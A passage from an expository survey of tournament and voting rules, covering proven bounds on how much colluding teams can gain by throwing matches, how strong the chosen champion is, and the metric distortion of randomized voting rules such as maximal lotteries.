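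- Exchange j's block with k's. Now i meets k in round h. If i and j still meet, they do so later, at the point where k used to await j. All the opponents after that point lost to j, so j wins the title honestly.

The three draws in the running example fit this exactly. Let c be the team that might throw its match to a. In the draw with a against c and b against d, c knocks out a and then loses the final to b, so the draw is bad and b is k. Exchanging a with b gives the second draw, b against c and a against d, and exchanging c with b gives the third, a against b and c against d. The joint gain is exactly 1/3.

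The harder part is to show that no two bad draws share a partner. After the first exchange, k is the first opponent on j's path that beat j, so k can be identified and the exchange undone. The second exchange could be undone in the same way if k were the first opponent on i's path that beat j, but i may have met other such teams earlier, inside its own block. For each of these teams, the proof swaps the part of the draw the team came through with the part that supplied j's opponent in the same round. Because j beat all of those opponents, k can again be identified and every step reversed. The two kinds of partner can't coincide, because k would play j before either met i in the first kind, whereas k would play i before either met j in the second.

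All this assumes that the teams agree on their deal before they know the draw. Once a bad draw is public, the pair may be able to raise the chance that one of them wins from 0 to 1, a gain three times the bound. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest publishing brackets as late as possible. A league that uses the Bracket only to pick a champion from finished results can wait until after the last match. Schneider and colleagues also warn that raising the chance of an Olympic gold medal by even a third is worth a great deal, so penalties for match-fixing may have to be severe even under the best rule.

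#### Two shorter proofs

King of the Hill also attains 1/3. Consider the group made up of two colluding teams, u and v, and every remaining team that beat at least one of them. The first prince drawn from this group is equally likely to be any of its members. If the group is only u and v, one of them will win whatever the result of their match. If it has three or more members and the prince is neither u nor v, at least one of the pair is eliminated with the prince, so the result of their match never matters. If the prince is u or v, the pair does better when the other one beat the prince. Schvartzman and colleagues conclude that any given fix can therefore help for only one prince out of at least three.

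Ding and Weinberg treat Death Match in a similar way. A deal between u and v has an effect only if the official draws them against each other, which is one of many equally likely matches in each round. They show that as long as the deal could still matter, at least two other matches would end the temptation. Look at the teams that beat exactly one of the pair:

- If there are none, u and v are in identical positions, and it makes no difference which of them survives.
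- If there are two or more, each of them might meet the one it beat and eliminate it.
- If there is exactly one, w, which beat u but not v, then w against u removes u. Drawing w against v removes w, after which u and v are in identical positions.

The probability that the temptation ends before u and v meet is therefore at least 2/3, and their joint gain is at most 1/3.

### Multiplying a small chance

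*On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (2024) treats the problem of two colluding teams as completely settled, because three simple rules limit a pair's gain to the lowest cap possible, 33 percentage points. But that cap still allows a pair with almost no chance of winning to improve its chance many times over. In the running example, c and d have no chance under the Bracket, and d can raise their combined chance to 1/3 by losing to c, so no multiple of their original chance limits their final one.

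Ding and colleagues therefore ask by what *factor* a deal can raise a pair's chance. The three-team cycle again gives a lower bound, 3/2, because some pair can raise its chance from at most 2/3 to 1. They prove that Death Match never exceeds this factor. It reaches 3/2 in the running example, where c and d have a combined chance of 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9, which would rise to 1/3 if d lost to c.

The proof considers which team is eliminated first. If it is neither of the pair, the remaining teams play a smaller Death Match, for which the bound already holds by induction. Throwing the match makes the thrower more likely to be eliminated first, which could break the bound only if the thrower had lost to just one team, x. But in that case, whenever x is eliminated first, the pair would have won without throwing the match, because the thrower would be undefeated among the remaining teams. This makes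 up the difference. The factor of 3/2 also implies the older bound. The pair's chance of winning after the throw is at most 1, and its chance before was at least two thirds of that, so it gains at most 1/3.

### Maximal lotteries under match-fixing

Suppose nobody is undefeated and team i lost only to j. The condition for i's column of the win-loss matrix is that $p_j$ is at least the combined chance of all the teams i beat, which is $1 - p_i - p_j$. Hence

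$$p_i + 2p_j \ge 1.$$

If no team is undefeated, a maximal lottery gives each team at most a 1/3 chance of winning. The inequality therefore holds only with equality, when $p_i = p_j = 1/3$. If j throws the match, i becomes champion and the pair's combined chance rises from 2/3 to 1. So when two teams make one of them undefeated, their joint gain is always exactly 1/3, and no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee a smaller maximum gain. Schvartzman and colleagues prove that a group of any size gains at most 1/2 by making a member undefeated.

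They give no bound for two teams whose deal leaves everyone with a defeat, and these deals turn out to be the ones to worry about. In the running example, a can lose to d without lowering its own chance, and this raises d's chance from 0 to 1/3. Replacing b with three teams that beat one another in a circle, and c with another such trio, makes the example worse. Each b-team beats two of the c-teams and loses to the third, and the other results stay as they were. The seven teams other than d now have three wins each among themselves, so each has a chance of 1/7. Team d beat three of them and lost to four, and has no chance.

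If a now throws its match to d, then a beats the b-teams, the b-teams beat d, and d beats a. The maximal lottery gives a and d a chance of 1/3 each and the b-teams 1/9 each. The c-teams drop out, because the drawn team beats any of them with probability 5/9. Larger odd groups, in which each b-team beats just over half of the c-teams, make the deal still more profitable:

| Teams in the league | a's chance | d's chance | Joint gain |
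|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% → 33% | 0 → 33% | 33% |
| 8 | 14% → 33% | 0 → 33% | 52% |
| 20 | 5% → 33% | 0 → 33% | 61% |

The joint gain approaches 2/3 as the league grows but never reaches it. If no team is undefeated after the deal, each team has at most a 1/3 chance of winning, so the pair has at most 2/3 between them. The pair must also have had some chance before the deal. If neither team had any, changing the result of their match would not change the lottery, because the old one would still pass every column test. The win-loss maximal lottery therefore has a worst case of 2/3 for pairs, twice that of the Bracket, King of the Hill or Death Match.

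Under the margin version, two teams can raise their combined chance of winning the tournament by nearly 100 percentage points if the teams meet often enough. Suppose three teams play each other nine times, and a beats b 9–0, b beats c 6–3 and c beats a 6–3. Teams a and b then have a 20% chance each, and c has 60%. If a lets b win four of their nine matches, a and b rise to 43% each and c falls to 14%.

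The large examples need very specific results, and the colluding teams have to know nearly all of them in advance. In a group of four, by contrast, more than a third of the possible outcomes are the running example with the teams renamed. In each of these, the team in a's position can give the team in d's position a one-third chance of the title without reducing its own chance.

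## What if more teams collude, results are uncertain, or teams put themselves first?

The best rules cap two teams' joint gain at 1/3, but a sponsor may own three teams, or a country may send four. A larger group can fix more matches, and no Condorcet-consistent rule can cap its joint gain at 1/3.

Arrange 2k − 1 teams in a circle where each beats the next k − 1, so each has lost only to the k − 1 teams before it. Take any k neighbours. The last of them lost only to the others, who can make it undefeated by losing to it on purpose. There are 2k − 1 such groups and each team belongs to k of them, so the groups' combined chances add up to k. At least one group therefore starts with a chance of k/(2k − 1) or less, and its joint gain is at least

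$$1 - \frac{k}{2k-1} = \frac{k-1}{2k-1}.$$

This bound is 1/3 for two teams, 2/5 for three and 3/7 for four, and it approaches 1/2 as the group grows. In 2016 Schneider and colleagues conjectured that this bound can be reached for every group size k. Under a weaker version of the conjecture, some rule prevents groups of any size from gaining more than 1/2.

### Why large groups can gain more than half

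Schvartzman and colleagues refuted both versions, and their argument leads back to the maximal lottery. Suppose some rule did cap every group's joint gain at 1/2. Take a small tournament and replace each team with 2z − 1 clones, arranged in a circle where each beats the next z − 1. Let $p_i$ be the combined chance of team i's clones. Some z neighbours among them have at most a fraction z/(2z − 1) of $p_i$. If they collude with all the clones of every team that beat i, they can make one of their number undefeated. Their combined chance must therefore be at least 1/2 already:

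$$\sum_{j \text{ beat } i} p_j + \frac{z}{2z-1}\,p_i \;\ge\; \frac12.$$

As z grows, z/(2z − 1) approaches 1/2. In the limit, the inequality requires a team drawn from p to beat i at least as often as it loses to i, which is the definition of a maximal lottery. So if any rule limits every group's gain to at most 1/2, the maximal lottery must too.

It doesn't. By computer search, Schvartzman and colleagues found a six-team tournament in which three teams raise their combined chance from 4/9 to 1. The following results have the same effect, with u, v and w as the colluders:

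| Team | Beat | Chance | Chance if u loses to w |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | v, w, y, z | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **v** | w, x, y | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| **w** | x, z | 0 | 1/3 |
| **x** | u | 1/3 | 0 |
| **y** | w, x, z | 1/9 | 0 |
| **z** | v, x | 1/9 | 0 |

The colluders need to throw only one match. Once w has beaten u, the three colluders form a cycle, and each of the other teams has lost to two of them. Their joint gain is 5/9, and u gives up nothing.

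To turn this into a tournament where every rule fails, Schvartzman and colleagues replace each of the six teams with 313 clones. They conclude that no rule can hold 939 colluding teams to 1/2 in a league of 1,878. The figure of 939 is too low for the proof as written. The inequality above requires coalitions that contain every clone of every team that beat i, and in any six-team tournament some team has at least three defeats, so one of these coalitions has at least 3 × 313 + 157 = 1,096 members. The conjecture is still false, because a counterexample of any size disproves it. This has no practical consequence for a real league. For up to seven teams, the same researchers found numerous rules that seemed to stay within 1/2.

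They also built the first rule with a cap below 1 for groups of every size. An undefeated team wins. Otherwise, the official draws from the maximal lottery with probability 2/3, and from all the teams with equal odds with probability 1/3. There are two kinds of deal to check:

- If the group makes a member undefeated, it must contain that member and every team that beat it. The maximal lottery already gave such a group at least 1/2, so its chance was at least 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and it gains at most 2/3.
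- If nobody becomes undefeated, the equal draw is the same before and after. Only the maximal lottery's part can change, and it carries 2/3 of the probability.

The equal draw is a crude addition because it gives even very weak teams a chance of the title. In a four-team tournament where three teams beat each other in a cycle and all beat the fourth, the fourth team wins the title with probability 1/12. The rule also isn't monotone, since the maximal lottery isn't. But the Bracket and King of the Hill, which are optimal against collusion by pairs, let large groups of colluding teams gain almost the entire probability of winning.

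### Three colluding teams

With three colluders, the circle of five teams shows that the worst-case gain is at least 2/5, and nobody knows whether any rule achieves that bound. *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match* (Dinev and Weinberg, 2023) shows that the worst case for Death Match is exactly 31/60, or just under 52%.

Their calculations use a recursion on the first elimination. Write $P_S(T)$ for the chance that a member of the group S wins tournament T, $\ell_v$ for the number of matches v lost, and T − v for the tournament without v. Team v goes out first in $\ell_v$ of the n(n − 1)/2 equally likely first matches, so

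$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,P_S(T) = \sum_v \ell_v\,P_S(T-v).$$

A league of five is enough to reach 31/60. Suppose u beat x and y but lost to v and w, while x and y both beat v and w. Also, v beat w and x beat y. The colluders are again u, v and w:

| First team out | Matches it lost | Colluders' chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | 2 | 0 |
| **v** | 2 | 2/3 |
| **w** | 3 | 2/3 |
| **x** | 1 | 1/2 |
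| **y** | 2 | 1/2 |

In the last four rows, the remaining teams form the running example under other names, so their chances are the ones already calculated. The weighted average gives u, v and w a joint chance of winning of 29/60. If v and w both throw their matches to u, then u is undefeated and wins, so the joint chance rises by 31/60 to 1.

Earlier proofs for colluding pairs matched each draw in which cheating helps with two in which it can't. Such a matching is unlikely to produce a number like 31/60, so Dinev and Weinberg identified the worst tournament and used the recursion to show that no other is worse.

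Colluders can also be copies of a single entrant. Dinev and Weinberg prove that if a team with at least one defeat enters more and more copies of itself under Death Match, their combined chance of winning falls towards zero, even if they fix every match among themselves. In a circle of three where one team enters as m copies, the recursion gives the copies a combined chance of 2m/((m + 1)(m + 2)). One entry has a 33% chance, and ten copies have 15% between them. This deters a team from flooding the field, but a rival who could enter copies on that team's behalf could use them to harm it.

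#### Rewarding the teams that could make a champion

*On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three*, by Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, lowers the cap for three teams to 1/2 with a rule called *SignificantOnly*. Three teams can make one of their number undefeated only if it has lost at most two matches and the others include every team that beat it. The rule finds all such pairs and trios and gives their members most of the probability in advance, so that they have less to gain. For six or more teams, it works as follows:

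- An undefeated team wins.
- If two or three teams have exactly one defeat, they and the teams that beat them always number three in total. Each gets 1/3.
- If one team has exactly one defeat, it and the team that beat it get 1/3 each. A team with two defeats and the two that beat it get 1/9 each, unless they already have 1/3. Any other teams share what is left.
- If the best record is two defeats, every team with that record, and every team that beat one, gets 1/6. Any other teams share what is left.
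- If every team has at least three defeats, all have equal chances.

The probabilities never add up to more than 1, because at most six teams can belong to these pairs and trios. In the fourth case, a trio that can make a member undefeated already has a combined winning probability of 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, so it gains at most 1/2. In the third case, it already has at least 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, so it gains at most 4/9. The harder part of the proof deals with collusion that moves a tournament from one case to another. The rule is also monotone, and a pair can gain at most 1/3, which is the best possible bound.

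The last case makes the rule a poor choice for a large league. If twenty teams play a round robin and every match is a coin flip, the chance that any team loses at most two matches is below 1%. So the rule nearly always ignores the results and gives all twenty teams an equal chance of winning.

The same paper offers two ways to handle larger groups of colluding teams or lower the cap on their joint gain. One is a knockout in which d teams meet at a time. A team that beats all the others in its set of d goes through, and if no team beats all the others, the official picks one of the d at random. For any fixed number k of colluders, a large enough d keeps their joint gain below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of teams in the tournament. The proven limits are high, at about 81% for three colluders with d = 5 and 90% for four with d = 7.

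The other approach would extend a good rule for a small league to a large one. The official splits the large league at random into equal groups, draws one team from each group's top cycle, and applies the small rule to these finalists. Colluders rarely end up in the same group. If someone found a rule for 25 teams that always picks from the top cycle and limits three colluders to 2/5, this method would limit them to about 49.6% in any larger league, slightly better than SignificantOnly.

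| Colluding teams | No rule can guarantee less than | Best cap so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/7 | 2/3 |
| Any number | slightly more than 1/2 | 2/3 |

### When the other results are still open

All these bounds assume that the colluders know how every other match will end. Ding and Weinberg replace certainty with probabilities. In their model, matches are independent, and a number e between 0 and 1/2 limits how uneven they can be: each team wins each match with a probability between 1/2 − e and 1/2 + e. So e = 0 makes every match a coin flip, and e = 1/2 allows certain results. They prove that two teams' joint gain under Death Match or the Bracket is at most

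$$\frac{e}{3} + \frac{2e^2}{3} = \frac13\cdot\left(\frac12+e\right)\cdot 2e,$$

and that no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee less. At e = 1/2 the formula gives 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, as it should.

| Highest chance any team has in a match | e | Largest joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 70% | 0.2 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.3 | 16% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 24% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 33% |

The factor of 1/3 on the right-hand side comes from the earlier proofs, where there are at least two harmless outcomes for each draw in which the colluders meet. The other factors bound the gain from throwing that match. Throwing it changes the result only if the thrower would have won, which has probability at most 1/2 + e. The partner who advances instead is only slightly better placed for the rest of the tournament. If one match remains, the difference is at most (1/2 + e) − (1/2 − e) = 2e, and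 further matches can only shrink it.

Three teams show that the bound can't be lower. Let a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, each with probability q = 1/2 + e. The three pairs' combined chances add up to 2 under any rule. Now let a throw its match to b. Team b is undefeated if it also beats c, which has probability q. With probability (1 − q)², b loses to c and c loses to a, so the three form a circle in the other direction. The other two pairs have a similar deal. Over all three deals, the pairs' chances after the throw add up to 3q + 2(1 − q)², because the circle contributes 2 in total each time it occurs. The three joint gains therefore add up to

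$$3q + 2(1-q)^2 - 2 = q(2q-1) = 2e\left(\tfrac12+e\right),$$

and at least one pair gains a third of this or more.

The low figures in the table apply to teams that agree to collude early. By the last round of a league, most results are known, and the figure for two teams that still have to play each other may be back at 33%. Ding and Weinberg leave open whether King of the Hill does as well under uncertainty, because their proof only works if each team plays at most one match per round, while a prince faces all the remaining teams in the same round.

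### A team that values itself more than its partner

A joint gain is a good measure of the temptation to collude only if a team is happy to see its partner win, and usually it isn't. The partner may not share the prize, officials may punish both teams, and losing on purpose damages a team's reputation. At the other extreme, if teams care only about themselves, several simple rules prevent all deals between pairs.

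Pennock and colleagues model the cases between these extremes with a number λ that measures selfishness. A team will sacrifice some of its own chance of winning only if the pair's joint gain is more than λ times that sacrifice, so its partner must gain more than λ + 1 times what the team loses. With λ = 0, only the combined chance matters, and with λ = 1, each team counts its own chance double. The question is how selfish teams must be for some monotone, Condorcet-consistent rule to leave no pair with a reason to collude.

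In the three-team circle, a rule can prevent collusion only if λ is at least 1. If a beat b, a could instead throw the match and make b undefeated. To prevent this deal, a rule needs $1 - p_b \le (\lambda+1)p_a$. Adding the conditions for all three pairs gives 3 − 1 ≤ λ + 1, so λ ≥ 1.

The older rules need far more selfish teams, because of the star that lost only to its nemesis. Under most of them the nemesis has very little chance of its own to give up, while the star has a lot to gain:

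| Rule | λ needed to stop this deal, with n teams | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized Voting Caterpillar | n/2 − (n − 2)/(n − 1) | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| Top Cycle Rule, Randomized Death Match, winner-stays-on chain | n − 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Iterative Condorcet Rule | n(n − 1)/4 − 1/2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |

With twenty teams, a nemesis under Death Match would have to value its own chance 19 times as much as the star's before it refused to help. For the Bracket, King of the Hill and the maximal lottery, no λ is high enough to prevent collusion, because under each of them some team can help another without lowering its own chance.

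Pennock and colleagues conjecture that λ = 1 is enough for a well-designed rule. They used linear programming to find suitable rules for up to six teams, but the number of possible tournaments grows too fast to go much further. For four teams they describe every such rule. In the running example, one of these rules sets the chances of winning at 4/9 for a, 2/9 for b, 3/9 for c and 0 for d. Team c has only one win, but it could make a undefeated by throwing that match, so its chance must be high enough to deter it. Every four-team rule that works at λ = 1 gives c a better chance than b, which has two wins. Anyone who thinks b had the better tournament may see this as a serious drawback of rules that keep teams honest.

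### The first rules for moderately selfish teams

Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*, found the first rule whose λ doesn't grow with the number of teams. Their first attempt gives each team a score that grows by a roughly constant factor with each extra win, and a chance of winning the tournament proportional to that score. One match then changes most teams' chances only by a limited factor, and no pair can multiply its combined chance by more than 3.5. But a nemesis with one win still gives up almost nothing by throwing that match. Their second rule therefore also credits each team with the scores of the teams it beat, so that beating the star adds a lot to a team's score. This rule works for λ = 11.

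Ding and colleagues compared the different measures of temptation in September 2026. A team can't sacrifice more than the chance it has. If a pair starts with a combined chance P and a rule works for λ, the pair can therefore end with at most P + λP. The selfishness condition thus implies a multiplicative limit of 1 + λ. That in turn implies an additive one: if the final chance P′ is at most (1 + λ)P, the joint gain is

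$$P' - P \;\le\; P'\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\right) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The implications don't hold in reverse. The Bracket has the best possible additive limit, but it lets c and d raise their combined chance from zero in the running example. The 2025 rule based on win counts has a multiplicative limit of 3.5, and Death Match has the best possible one, 3/2, but for any fixed λ both rules fail once the league is large enough.

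#### Paying the team that beat the favourite

Ding and colleagues' new rule, *BlockBonusedWinStrength*, works for λ = 2 and relies on special treatment of teams with exactly one defeat. A league without an undefeated team has at most three such teams. The team that beat one of them is its *blocker*, and only the blocker can make that team undefeated by throwing a match. The rule must therefore give blockers a large enough chance of winning the league to deter them from throwing that match.

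It starts with a score of 1 for a team with one defeat, 1/3 for two defeats, 1/9 for three, and so on. A team's strength is one and a half times its own score plus the scores of all the teams it beat. Blockers then get a bonus, which depends on how many teams have one defeat:

| Teams with one defeat | Bonus |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89/36 to its blocker |
| 2 | 13/6 to the one that beat the other, and 17/12 to the team that beat it |
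| 3 | 7/6 to each, since they beat one another in a circle |

Each team's probability is its total divided by 143/12, plus an equal share of whatever probability is left. In the running example, a and b have one defeat each. Team a blocks b, and c blocks a. The totals are 5 for a, 13/6 for b, 35/12 for c and 5/6 for d, so their chances are 44%, 20%, 27% and 9%. Once again c is more likely to win than b, and d has a chance even though b covers it.

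The limit of 2 is exact for this rule. In a large league where the favourite lost only to its blocker and the other teams are evenly matched among themselves, the favourite's chance of winning is close to 13% and the blocker's is close to 29%. If the blocker throws their match, it loses 29 percentage points and the favourite gains 87, a ratio that approaches exactly three as the league grows. The joint gain is 58 percentage points, compared with the 33 that Death Match allows. A rule can thus satisfy the more demanding kind of condition and still offer two teams with the same owner a larger joint gain.

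The rule also depends heavily on some team being nearly undefeated, because scores fall quickly with each defeat. If every team in a league of twenty has lost at least five matches, the rule divides more than 90% of the probability equally among all the teams. The leader then has less than a 7% chance of the title, and a team that lost all nineteen matches has more than 4%.

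## How strong is the team that the draw picks?

Resistance to match-fixing is less valuable if a rule often picks weak teams. The simplest measure of a team's strength is the number of matches it won, and the definition of maximal lotteries directly implies a guarantee about that number.

### Counting the champion's wins

Adding up the column totals of $p^TM$ gives the drawn team's average number of wins minus its average number of defeats. No column total is negative, so the sum isn't either. If team x won $w_x$ of its n − 1 matches, then

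$$\sum_x p_x\big(w_x-(n-1-w_x)\big)\ge 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_x p_x w_x\ge\frac{n-1}{2}.$$

In the running example, a and b have two wins each and c has one, so the average is 5/3, which is above the guaranteed 3/2. The surplus comes from d's column, the only one with a positive total.

This guarantee is modest, because choosing a team uniformly at random also gives an average of exactly (n − 1)/2 wins, although that method would usually miss an undefeated team. The Top Cycle Rule meets the same bound. With k teams in the top cycle, its average is higher by (n − k)/2, so it does no better than a uniformly random choice when the top cycle contains every team.

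Suppose twenty teams are numbered from 1 to 20 and each beats every higher-numbered team except the next one. Team 1 loses only once and team 20 wins only once, yet the Top Cycle Rule gives every team a 1/20 chance, so its champion has 9.5 wins on average. The maximal lottery draws among teams 1, 2 and 3, which have 18, 18 and 17 wins.

The maximal lottery does less well in the tournament with a star and its nemesis, because it gives the nemesis a 1/3 chance for one win. The champion's average number of wins there, and in the running example, is:

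| Rule | Running example (most wins: 2) | Star and nemesis, eight teams (most wins: 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized Single Elimination Bracket | 2.00 | 6.0 |
| Randomized Death Match | 1.78 | 5.7 |
| Iterative Condorcet Rule | 1.75 | 5.6 |
| King of the Hill, random-order Banks draw | 1.75 | 5.4 |
| Winner-stays-on Markov chain | 1.70 | 5.2 |
| Randomized Voting Caterpillar | 1.67 | 4.9 |
| Maximal lottery | 1.67 | 4.3 |
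| Top Cycle Rule | 1.50 | 3.5 |

Since no team can win more than n − 1 matches, a maximal lottery's champion has on average at least half as many wins as the team with the most. The ratio can be close to 1/2. Suppose nine teams stand in a circle, each beating the next four, and all nine beat team a. Team a beats 100 further teams, each of which loses to five of the nine. The lottery draws only from the nine, who average about 61 wins, while a has 100. Larger circles, with many more teams outside them, bring the ratio as close to 1/2 as we like.

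### What a schedule can guarantee

Fischer and colleagues ask how well any voting tree, or any random choice of voting trees, can do by this measure. They divide the champion's wins by the most wins any team has, and look for the tournament where this ratio is lowest. Teams may appear in the schedule as often as the organisers like.

In a large league, no fixed schedule can guarantee a champion with much more than 3/4 as many wins as the top team. Suppose the league has three groups of k teams, where k is odd. Every team in the first group beats every team in the second, the second group beats the third in the same way, and the third beats the first. Within each group, all teams have equally many wins, so every team has about 1.5k wins in total. Suppose the champion comes from the first group. If the results inside the second group change so that one team beats all the others in it, that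 team has about 2k wins. The champion stays the same, because in a voting tree, results among teams that have identical records against every outsider never affect an outsider's chances.

Random schedules can do a little better. Suppose one of the three groups, chosen at random, gets a dominant team. A given schedule always picks its winner from the same group, so it picks from the changed group only one time in three. Its average ratio is therefore at most (3/4 + 3/4 + 1)/3 = 5/6. A mixture of schedules can't have a higher average than the best single schedule, so its ratio is at most about 5/6 in at least one of the three tournaments. The maximal lottery, which isn't limited to voting trees, also gets about 5/6 in these tournaments, because it picks each group with probability 1/3 and always picks the dominant team within the changed group.

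On the positive side, Fischer and colleagues prove that chance can guarantee about half of the most wins. Their rule is a very long Caterpillar in which teams enter at random, again and again, and its odds approach those of the winner-stays-on chain. The proof for the chain is short. If $\ell_x$ is the number of x's defeats, the chain's balance equation says that $\ell_x p_x$ equals the combined share of the teams x beat. Multiplying by $2p_x$, adding $p_x^2$ and summing over all teams gives

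$$\sum_x(2\ell_x+1)\,p_x^2=\Big(\sum_x p_x\Big)^2=1.$$

The league has n(n − 1)/2 defeats in total, so the numbers $2\ell_x+1$ add up to n². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on sums of products,

$$\Big(\sum_x(2\ell_x+1)\,p_x\Big)^2\le\sum_x(2\ell_x+1)\cdot\sum_x(2\ell_x+1)\,p_x^2=n^2.$$

The champion therefore wins, on average, at least half of its n − 1 matches. Fischer and colleagues also show that when this average is only slightly more than half, nearly every team has won about half its matches. The chain then misses a few outstanding teams, but it rarely picks a bad one.

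Without chance, the known guarantees are far weaker. An ordinary knockout with 1,024 teams ensures only that the champion has beaten ten opponents. Iglesias, Ince and Loh (2012), in *Computing with voting trees*, raised the guarantee for n teams from log₂ n to about √(2n). Their construction starts with a schedule for n teams that guarantees k wins, and extends it to n + k + 1 teams:

- Set one team aside, and run the old schedule on every possible group of n of the others. At least k + 1 different winners emerge, since otherwise some group of n would contain none of them.
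- Match the team set aside separately against each of these winners, and let the survivors play on. Either it beats them all, which gives it k + 1 wins, or the champion is a team that beat it and already had k other wins.

With 991 teams this guarantees 44 wins, although some team in such a league always has at least 495.

A tall, balanced knockout with random entries can strongly favour a weak team, even though the champion has to survive many rounds. Suppose x beat y, y beat three other teams, and those three all beat x. If each place in the knockout goes to a random team, x starts with 20% of the places. With 1,024 places and ten rounds, x takes the title about 96% of the time, although it has one win in the round-robin and y has three. By the late rounds, the three teams that could beat x have mostly lost to y. As more rounds are added, the advantage keeps moving around the cycle formed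 by x, y and the other three teams.

Fischer and colleagues hoped that the right height might avoid the problem. Long and Wagner (2019), in *The Performance Guarantee of Randomized Perfect Voting Trees*, showed that for infinitely many league sizes, no tall enough knockout of this kind guarantees a fixed fraction of the wins. They found six ways to split a league into three groups arranged in a circle. In every tall enough knockout, for at least one of these splits, the title almost always goes to a team from a small group that beat only another small group. Their theorem doesn't cover the ordinary random bracket, in which each team appears once.

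### Distance from the voters

In an election, a candidate can win many contests narrowly and still be a poor choice for the electorate. One way to measure this is to treat voters and candidates as points in a space, with each voter ranking the candidates from nearest to farthest. The points could be positions on political questions, or addresses if the vote is on where to build a library. The best candidate has the smallest average distance to the voters, but the rule uses only the rankings.

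Suppose a and b stand two kilometres apart. Of 100 voters, 49 live next to a, and 51 live almost exactly halfway, slightly nearer to b. The voters' average distance is 0.51 km to a and 1.49 km to b. A majority prefers b, so every Condorcet-consistent rule elects b, even though its average distance is 2.9 times that of a. The same ballots could come from 51 voters living next to b and 49 living halfway, in which case b is the right choice.

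A rule's *metric distortion* is the largest such ratio over all elections and all positions that fit the ballots. If the rule involves chance, the ratio uses the average distance over the draw. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, recall why no rule without chance can have a distortion below 3. If two voters disagree about two candidates, whichever candidate the rule picks may be three times as far from the voters on average as the other. Tossing a coin reduces the largest possible ratio in that election to 2.

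A Condorcet winner b is never more than three times as far away as the best candidate, o. Let D be the distance between them, and let s be the share of voters who prefer b to o, which is at least 1/2. Each of these voters is at least D/2 from o, so the average distance to o is at least sD/2. Choosing b instead adds at most D for each of the remaining voters, or (1 − s)D on average. The ratio is therefore at most

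$$1+\frac{(1-s)D}{sD/2}=\frac2s-1\le 3.$$

Charikar and colleagues prove that a maximal lottery has the same limit of 3 even without a Condorcet winner. They use vote shares as payoffs, which gives the margin version. For each distance t, they separate the candidates within t of o from those farther away, and let P be the lottery's chance of electing one of the farther candidates. At level t, the lottery's extra distance is at most P/2, while twice the distance to o contributes at least P/2. Summing over all t shows that the extra distance is at most twice the distance to o.

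No rule that uses only pairwise vote shares can have a distortion below 3. Frank and Lederer (2024) showed in *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* that the lowest possible distortion is 4 for rules that use only who beat whom, and that the win-loss maximal lottery achieves it. This is another reason to prefer the margin version in elections. But a distortion of 3 isn't impressive for a lottery, because drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice also achieves it, as do some rules that don't use chance. Worst cases may also exaggerate the differences between rules. In Frank and Lederer's experiments, some classical rules did only slightly worse on average than rules designed for low distortion.

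### Going below 3

A maximal lottery does worst in elections where nearly half of the voters are very close to the best candidate. Charikar and colleagues therefore mix it with another rule that does well in those elections. This rule elects a random voter's favourite among the candidates who pass a version of the covering test based on vote shares. With suitable weights, the mixture has a distortion below 2.753.

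In August 2026, Frank's *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* and Ye's *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* independently reduced this to 5/2 by using each of two rules half the time. The first rule is a maximal lottery. In the second, each candidate starts with a score equal to its number of first-choice votes, and all voters steadily reduce the score of the remaining candidate they like least. This rule picks each candidate with probability proportional to its average score during the process. Ye shows that changing the weights can't help, because in some elections the lottery's distortion is close to 3 and the second rule's is close to 2, and in others the reverse is true.

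A month later, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, did better without mixing rules. They changed the game behind the maximal lottery. One player, the defender, chooses a lottery and draws k candidates from it, while the attacker names a single candidate. A random voter then picks her favourite of the k + 1, and the player who supplied it wins. The defender's optimal lottery is called a *stable k-lottery*, and the attacker can beat it with probability at most 1/(k + 1). To elect someone, the organisers draw from it once. Its exact distortion is

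$$1+\frac{2}{k}\left(1+(k-1)(k+1)^{-1/(k-1)}\right)\qquad(k\ge2).$$

| Candidates the defender draws | Distortion |
|---|---|
| 1 (maximal lottery) | 3 |
| 2 or 3 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 2.58 |
| Ever more (approaches a random ballot) | approaches 3 |

A maximal lottery gives no special weight to first choices, while a random ballot considers only first choices. The best values of k lie between these extremes. Drawing k at random helps further, and Shah (2026) reached about 2.14 this way in *Draw, Then Draw*. Cai, Frank and colleagues allow a still wider choice of payoffs and reach 2.1248. No rule can get below 2.1126, so little room for improvement remains. The main ideas of their analysis came from the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

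### Publishing a short list

These lotteries may spread their chances over many candidates, which makes the draw hard to explain. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (February 2026), Cai, Gao and colleagues asked whether organisers could instead publish a short list and draw from it with equal odds. They proved that a list of some fixed length, on which names may repeat, is enough to bring the distortion below 3, however many voters and candidates there are. A list of names drawn from a maximal lottery can also bring the distortion as close to 3 as desired, and the length needed depends only on how close it has to be.

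They also show that every candidate a maximal lottery can elect has a distortion of at most 4 + √17, or about 8.1. The guarantee of 3 is an average, so an unlucky draw may do considerably worse than 3.

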